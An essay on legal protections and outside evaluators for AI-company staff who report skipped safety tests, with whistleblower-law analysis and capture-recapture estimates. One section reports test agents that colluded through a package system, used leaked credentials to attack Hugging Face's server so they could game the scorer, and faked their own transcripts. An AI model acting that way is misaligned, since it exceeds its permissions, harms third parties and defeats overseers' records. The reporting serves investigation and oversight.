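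The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a Justice Department policy of presuming against charges for companies that report their own crimes. To qualify, a company must report promptly, at most 120 days after an internal complaint, and meet other conditions, which include identifying the people involved. An employee who confesses to a crime internally could therefore give the company a reason to report the employee quickly to protect itself. Skipping a test probably wouldn't be a crime, but lying to investors about it could be.

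Employees can hire their own lawyers before they say anything. They can also show those lawyers some confidential material, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal research organisation. Since 2016, a US federal law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover the employee's part in the breach itself, such as skipping a test.

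### California's two laws

An engineer in San Francisco who skips a safety test and reports it to a manager could lose their job, and a freelance tester at the same company who does the same could lose their contract. Two California laws might help in such cases, and most of the leading US developers have their headquarters in the state.

The older one is the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024). It bans retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation, whether to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It has no exception for employees who took part in the violation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in one. The engineer would therefore have been in a stronger position before skipping the test, because they could have refused without admitting to anything the company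 could punish.

Section 1102.5 does not cover a breach of company policy that breaks no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, turned some of those breaches into violations of state law. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If a company commits to a particular test in its framework and an engineer skips it, the company may have broken the law, and any employee can report that under section 1102.5.

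The fine for such a breach can reach $1 million, and only the company pays it. The engineer therefore faces no new legal penalty, but the fine gives the company another reason to be angry with them.

California's SB 53 gives further rights to staff whose job is to evaluate, control or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents, whom it calls "covered employees". They can also report a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve an AI model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

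An engineer who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities would probably count as a covered employee. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered. A narrower reading would cover only the team that deals with catastrophic risks, and the courts may have to decide which reading applies.

### The anonymous channel and the state hotline

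Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and share the reports quarterly with their officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel. SB 53 does not prohibit companies from trying to identify the sender.

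An employee needs only a good-faith belief to send a report through the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" what they report to be protected from retaliation. This difference should matter less to people who report themselves, since an engineer usually knows whether they ran a test, though they could still be wrong about whether the framework required it.

Covered employees can instead report to the state Attorney General, including through a whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality in these outside channels. An older part of the Labor Code does require officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review. Under SB 53, the Attorney General may send an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Officials must first strongly consider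 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the list does not include the danger to an employee who has confessed to a breach in the report.

### Whether the company can still dismiss the engineer

If the engineer sues under SB 53, they have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

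How this rule applies to a self-report is unclear. Taken literally, it favours the engineer, because without the report the company wouldn't have known about the skipped test and couldn't have dismissed anyone for it. A court could instead consider what the company would have done if an auditor had found the skipped test. No court appears to have decided the question under SB 53.

*Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016) involved a different law, which protects railway workers. A track worker reported an injury. While investigating it, the railway learned that he had taken used railway ties, and it dismissed him for theft. A jury sided with the worker, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict, reasoning that the report had led to the discovery but was not the legal cause of the dismissal. An engineer who deliberately reported the violation itself might have a better argument, because Koziara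 had reported an injury and not the theft.

The company's treatment of other staff would be important evidence. If auditors had caught ten engineers skipping tests and the company had dismissed nine of them, it would have a strong case that it would also have dismissed the engineer who confessed. It would struggle to prove this if it had dismissed none of the ten.

Employers can also justify a dismissal by citing a reason other than the report, and someone who reports their own breach has already given them one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee,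 which she denies.

Courts can order temporary relief before the case ends, and SB 53 requires them to consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. Such an order can't stop a company from disciplining someone for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The engineer could argue that the skipped test is related because the report was about it.

### The argument over who should be covered

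The freelance tester has a much weaker case, because neither California law protects independent contractors. LawAI points out that AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee.

Workers employed by an outside firm and sent to an AI company are better protected than freelancers because they are employees of that firm, and section 1102.5 counts some client companies as employers too. If they copy training data and confess to the outside firm, the section protects the report only if the copying broke a law or regulation.

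An earlier version of SB 53, which LawAI described in 2025 before the bill passed, protected contractors as well as employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The final law protects fewer people than the early version of the bill would have, but it lets them report more. The early version set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the only company violation it let people report was a false or misleading statement about managing critical risks. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 and protects reports of any violation of the new transparency rules.

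Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the law's qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive, and criticizes its lack of compensatory and punitive damages. LawAI notes that California's law, read literally, would protect a report about a risk of 49 deaths only if the company had also broken a law. New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

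One argument for the narrower scope is that the people who manage these risks can judge them best, so their reports should be better informed. LawAI also warns that an overly broad law could let companies obtain competitors' secrets by hiring their staff. LawAI thought the early bill was clearly drafted to minimise controversy, and that approach had some success. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) lists a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the usually sceptical commentators who reacted favourably.

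That reaction came while the bill still covered contractors, so it is poor evidence that supporters had to drop contractors from the bill. But the legislature added the transparency rules later and may have needed to give something up in return. The argument about expertise doesn't justify excluding contractors either, since a freelance red-teamer may understand a model's dangers better than most employees.

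SB 53's limit on which employees are covered matters less to self-reporters than the critics suggest. Any employee can still report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5, and the people who skip safety tests are mostly those whose job is to run them. Contractors lose far more from the narrower scope.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

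A person who won a retaliation case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights, so the OpenAI exit agreements of 2024 could not have blocked a protected report.

The AI bill would ban retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information. Reporting a skipped test would normally be lawful even if skipping it wasn't, so an employee who took part could still be protected. Some older laws are harsher on participants. The US aviation whistleblower law, for example, excludes employees who deliberately cause a safety violation, unless their employer directed them to. The AI bill uses the aviation law's complaint procedure but leaves out that exclusion. An employer could still defend a dismissal by proving that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report.

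Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill does not protect people who report that a company ignored its own safety procedures, unless the failure also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed. California's law is stronger on this point. An engineer in Texas who reports skipping a test on a model that turned out to be harmless might have no federal protection.

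Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

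### Europe's rules and the AI Office's tool

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, freelancers, former staff, job applicants, volunteers and people who work for contractors and suppliers. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the act, with protection due to begin in August 2026. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so an engineer in Paris could report a skipped evaluation as a possible breach of EU law.

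The directive covers the reporter's own liability more explicitly than the American laws do. Reporters are not liable for breaking a confidentiality rule if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, or for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. But under Article 21, ordinary law still applies to acts that are unrelated to the report or unnecessary for revealing the breach. The engineer could therefore still face discipline for skipping the evaluation, because skipping it was not necessary for revealing the breach.

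An employer that punishes someone who reported a breach has to prove it had a justified reason, and the engineer's confession might give it one.

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reports about the AI Act. People can report in any official EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. The EU's whistleblower directive normally requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Protection against retaliation comes from the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco could send a report but probably couldn't use those laws to fight a dismissal in California.

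The table compares the four laws. None of them waives the penalty for a violation that the reporter committed.

| | Employees | Independent contractors | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | All in California | No | No |
| SB 53's added protection | Those responsible for critical safety risks | No | Catastrophic risks only |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | All, including former | Yes, including former | Substantial and specific dangers |
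| EU directive | All, including former | Yes | Only conduct that defeats a rule's purpose |

These laws could therefore encourage bystanders to report far more than participants. In the invented company from the first section, 30% of the 40 bystanders who knew of breaches reported them, as did 5% of the 60 participants. If a new law doubled the bystanders' rate and left the participants' rate unchanged, reports would rise from 15 to 27. Self-reports would fall from 20% of the total to 11%, and the company would learn nothing more about violations that only the participants knew of.

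### Rewards for people who took part

Some US agencies pay whistleblowers a share of the money they recover. These programmes deal with financial and corporate crime, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. But an AI company that told investors it had run a test when it hadn't might have broken securities law, in which case an engineer who reported it could apply to the SEC for a reward.

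The SEC pays 10–30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On a $20 million penalty, the engineer could receive between $2 million and $6 million. As the first section explained, the SEC may reduce the reward for a participant and offers no amnesty. It also cannot pay anyone convicted of a related crime. Debevoise reports that SEC awards fell steeply to $60 million in the agency's 2025 financial year.

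The Justice Department is stricter with participants. Under a pilot programme that began in 2024, it can reward people who report corporate crimes it didn't know about, but only if they played no more than a minimal part in them. That year, its Criminal Division separately began offering some participants agreements not to prosecute them if they disclosed certain financial and corporate crimes and cooperated fully. Someone facing prison would value such an agreement more than a reward, but the list of eligible crimes doesn't include breaking AI safety rules.

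Two parts of the US government treated Bradley Birkenfeld very differently after he reported a scheme he had taken part in. Birkenfeld had worked for the Swiss bank UBS, where he helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In 2007 he told US officials about the scheme and asked for immunity, which the Justice Department refused. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy the next year and was sentenced to 40 months in prison. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the criminal case. In September 2012, shortly after Birkenfeld's release, the US tax agency, the IRS, awarded him $104 million.

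Prosecutors said they charged him because he concealed his own dealings with a wealthy client. His supporters say he told other US authorities about that client. If the prosecutors were right, he went to prison because he confessed only in part, as fear encourages people to do.

The IRS could pay him because its rules deny a reward only to people convicted for planning and initiating the tax evasion, and he had merely taken part. He would have received nothing under the SEC's rule on related convictions. Even $104 million is a weak incentive for the next participant, who won't learn of any prison sentence or reward until years after deciding whether to confess.

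### What campaigners want changed

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers that AIWI published in July 2026, recommends protecting contractors, former staff, board members, job applicants and the outside organisations that evaluate models. Under its proposals, the law would also protect reports that are part of someone's normal work, so that a company can't dismiss a safety tester's warning as routine. The law would presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

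That presumption would help a bystander more than a participant, whose employer could point to the skipped test.

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The maximum civil penalty under section 1102.5 is $10,000 per violation, less than a week of that pay. Employees can also sue for their losses. The guide recommends setting fines as a share of the company's revenue and stating in the law that compensation includes lost equity. It also recommends temporary permission to stay in the US for foreign workers whose visas depend on their jobs, because an engineer who confesses and is fired could otherwise have to leave the country.

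The guide comes close to recommending leniency when it calls for immunity from criminal and civil liability "with respect to protected disclosures". This most naturally means that nobody could sue or prosecute a person for making the report. A generous court might extend the immunity to the violation described in the report, but lawmakers who wanted this result would need to say so and decide whether the immunity bound employers as well as prosecutors. The guide does not propose a waiver for people who report their own violations.

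### Missing figures and possible federal override

Outsiders can't yet tell how much staff use these channels. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish an annual report with anonymised totals for the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The totals will leave out reports that stay inside companies, and the law doesn't require a separate count of self-reports. The AI Office does not appear to have published figures for its tool.

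Congress could weaken California's law before the law produces much evidence. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft includes whistleblower protections but would stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. States could keep generally applicable laws.

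Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says a leaked version would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, overriding most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. The White House has also tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI rules (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states.

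Section 1102.5 would probably survive a federal override because it applies to every industry. But it protects an engineer who reports a skipped test only if skipping the test broke a law. If Congress cancelled the requirement that companies follow their published frameworks, many skipped tests would again breach only company policy, and California employees who reported them could lose their protection.

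## Outside evaluators, private interviews and checks against records

An engineer who can't rely on the law or the company's reporting channels might still talk to an outsider who already works on site. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would admit more outside evaluators, independent organisations that a developer allows to examine its models, records or staff. Evaluators can compare what staff tell them with the company's logs, and use the comparison to estimate how many violations appear in neither.

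### What evaluators can see and publish

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it interviewed key employees and drew on internal documents and written answers. But companies have often controlled what evaluators publish. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its tests of the GPT-5.6 Sol model, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

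Anthropic announced much broader access on 15 October. According to Reuters, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits, so METR would probably not see the record if an engineer had already confessed to a company lawyer.

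Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, though those inspectors answer to a government and Anthropic chose its own evaluator. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's permission to publish.

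OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

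On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a restriction under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so the evaluators might learn of a skipped test only by accident.

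METR's July framework for investigating AI incidents, which The Decoder described, already included interviews. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. It also called for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's summer pilot | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six, for four months |
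| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions | Broad summary, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what staff say |
| Can evaluators reveal that the company redacted something? | Yes, and dispute it | Not independently | They can explain the effect on their conclusions |

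### Whether a confession would stay private

Published accounts of these arrangements and of METR's proposal mention no protection for employees who disclose their own violations. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, but that is not a promise to forgive violations they reveal. An engineer in California couldn't safely rely on the state's whistleblower law (Labor Code section 1102.5) either, because it doesn't clearly cover disclosures to an evaluator from a nonprofit.

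It is also unclear whether Anthropic could find out who had spoken to METR. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware, and employers can often see activity on devices they issue. A frightened engineer would need to know whether a "private" interview means that the company never learns whom METR interviewed, or only that no manager sits in the room.

OpenAI can more easily identify Apollo's sources because it chooses them. Suppose Apollo writes that an engineer described skipping a test. OpenAI would have only five possible sources to consider if it had picked five people to be interviewed, compared with 40 if Apollo had interviewed 40 engineers of its own choosing.

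The rule on publishing what employees say creates another difficulty. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody ran a test, Apollo may be able to confirm this from the logs and publish it without relying on the engineer. But if the engineer says that a manager's deadline left no time for the test, there may be no document to prove it. Apollo would then have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim, and OpenAI would probably have to question the few people who could have made it.

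The rule is reasonable because an employee could be mistaken or want to hurt a manager, and publishing the accusation would make it look like an evaluator's finding. Apollo can also say when OpenAI declines to confirm a claim. But the rule makes it hardest to publish the information that only an interview can provide.

### The companies' reasons and the evaluators' replies

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They have discussed having their own staff observe evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators' computer systems can also be vulnerable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes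 they reached nothing sensitive.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

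More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Because the letter sets conditions for evaluators' work, the protection seems to be for them, not the staff they interview. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers would then at least know if METR had been unable to interview someone.

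Security is a better reason to escort evaluators while they read source code than while they interview staff. An engineer doesn't have to describe the model's design to explain that a launch date left no time for a test. Staff could still reveal technical details by accident, but the company could check the evaluators' draft report for secrets without learning who made each statement.

Evaluators also have reason to be cautious, because they need companies to invite them back. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from admitting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An employee who takes a risk by talking to an evaluator therefore has to trust that the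 evaluator won't soften the account to keep its access to the company.

### Why an interviewer might hear more than a hotline

An engineer who doesn't want to confess through a hotline can choose not to use it. In an interview, the evaluator can ask directly whether the engineer ran a particular test, and an engineer who wants to hide the truth must lie or openly refuse to answer. The evaluator can also ask for details that a vague written report leaves out. OpenAI's compliance staff can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, but a reporter can stop replying at any time.

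Staff have less reason to lie about things an evaluator can check against records. For example, an engineer gains little by claiming to have run a test if the evaluator has a log with no result for it. Cheaters in Höglinger and Jann's dice games were far more likely to confess when they could see that the computer might be recording the rolls. However, the games differed in other ways, and the players risked very little by confessing.

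The engineer's reason for skipping the test is much easier to hide. Suppose the company treats a missing test as an oversight unless it learns otherwise, and that an oversight costs the engineer 5% of a year's pay through a smaller bonus. A deliberate violation leads to dismissal, which costs the engineer a full year's pay. If there is a 10% chance that the company will discover the truth anyway, an engineer who claims to have forgotten the test expects to lose

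0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

of a year's pay. Telling the company the truth costs 100%.

If the engineer admits the truth only to an evaluator who promises confidentiality, and this raises the chance of the company finding out from 10% to 15%, the expected loss is about 19% of a year's pay. Honesty accounts for about 5% of a year's pay in that loss, instead of more than 85%, so a clear conscience or the wish to fix the problem might be enough to justify it.

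The result depends on how much the engineer trusts the evaluator. If the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance the company will find out, the expected loss rises to 52.5% of a year's pay. The October dismissals at OpenAI, and the reported fear of talking to outsiders that followed, could easily make staff that suspicious.

### What OpenAI's records revealed without a confession

The Hugging Face inquiry shows how much investigators can learn from records alone. The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left messages for one another in a system that stored software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using more than 70,000 messages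 and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The records showed what the agents did without any of them having to confess. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July and posted them to the board. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data, and hundreds of other agents joined in. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, which suggested that their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

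The records had important gaps. OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days. After they noticed that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. Some agents had also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that one command appeared in the record while another ran. An automated search found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases the researchers already knew about. All the faking they saw was small in scale, though they couldn't rule out more skilful examples.

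The researchers' estimate of how many agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts depended on the definition. A narrow definition gave at least 20%, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave around 50%. There was also so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The transcripts contained much less information about the people involved. The agents believed that a second AI model would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The researchers could establish that the check was missing, but they couldn't learn from an agent's transcript why someone had left it out. For that, someone would have to ask the people who set up the test. There may have been a good technical reason, and there is no evidence that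 anyone broke a rule.

AI agents write down much of their reasoning as they work, but engineers usually don't. A log can show that an engineer started a test at 6 p.m. and cancelled it ten minutes later. But unless someone mentioned the reason in a message, the records won't show whether the engineer thought the test was broken, obeyed a manager, or wanted to go home.

OpenAI and the researchers had also agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions about the models and the incident. They excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good its own investigation was. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data, but their inquiry wasn't designed to find out whether an employee had neglected a safety rule.

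### Estimating what both sources miss

If an evaluator has one list of incidents from staff reports and another from the logs, they can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

In an invented example, staff at an AI company report 20 skipped tests in a year. The logs show 30, and six tests are on both lists. Staff therefore reported six of the 30 logged incidents, or 20%. If they also reported 20% of the incidents that the logs missed, then their 20 reports represent a fifth of the true total:

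20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100.

The two lists contain 44 different incidents between them, so an estimated 56 are on neither.

| | In the logs | Not in the logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not reported | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that staff are no more likely to report an incident that appears in the logs than one that doesn't. But some incidents are easier to find in both sources. For example, if a whole team skips a test on a major launch, there will probably be gaps in the logs and many witnesses, whereas an engineer who skips a test alone on a minor update might leave no gaps and have no witnesses.

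Suppose there are really 180 incidents, 30 conspicuous and 150 obscure. Staff report ten of the conspicuous incidents and the logs show 15, with five on both lists. Staff also report ten of the obscure incidents and the logs show 15, but only one is on both lists. The totals are still 20 reported, 30 logged and six on both lists, so the formula still gives 100 incidents, 80 too few.

The evaluator could reduce this error by making separate estimates for major launches and minor updates. In this example, that would give the correct totals of 30 and 150. However, the estimate of 150 depends on a single match, and with two matches it would fall to 75.

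Fear of self-incrimination causes a similar error. Staff have less reason to hide incidents they think are in the logs, so they may report those more readily than others. Suppose the evaluator shows engineers the log entries before asking about skipped tests, and they report six more of the logged incidents as a result. There are now 26 reports and 12 matches, so the estimate falls to 65, even though the number of skipped tests hasn't changed. Showing people the records may get more answers, but an evaluator who wants to estimate the total should collect their reports first.

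The estimate can also be too high. If staff don't report incidents that they assume the company has already logged, the evaluator will find too few matches. Vague reports have the same effect. If two of the six matching reports were too vague for the evaluator to connect with a log entry, it would count four matches and estimate 150 incidents.

Chance also affects the estimate when the numbers are this small. Even if all the assumptions were correct and there were exactly 100 incidents, the number of matches would typically vary by about two from year to year. Four matches would give an estimate of 150, and eight would give 75. So a company could learn that it was probably failing to detect a large share of its skipped tests, but it couldn't use the method to tell whether a new policy had reduced them by 10%.

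The evaluator needs enough detail to match each report to a log entry, and that detail may identify the person who made the report. A hotline that removed all the details to protect its users would make matching impossible. But an outside evaluator could keep the detailed reports, do the matching itself and give the company only the three totals. The company would have to let the evaluator interview staff privately and keep its notes from the company.
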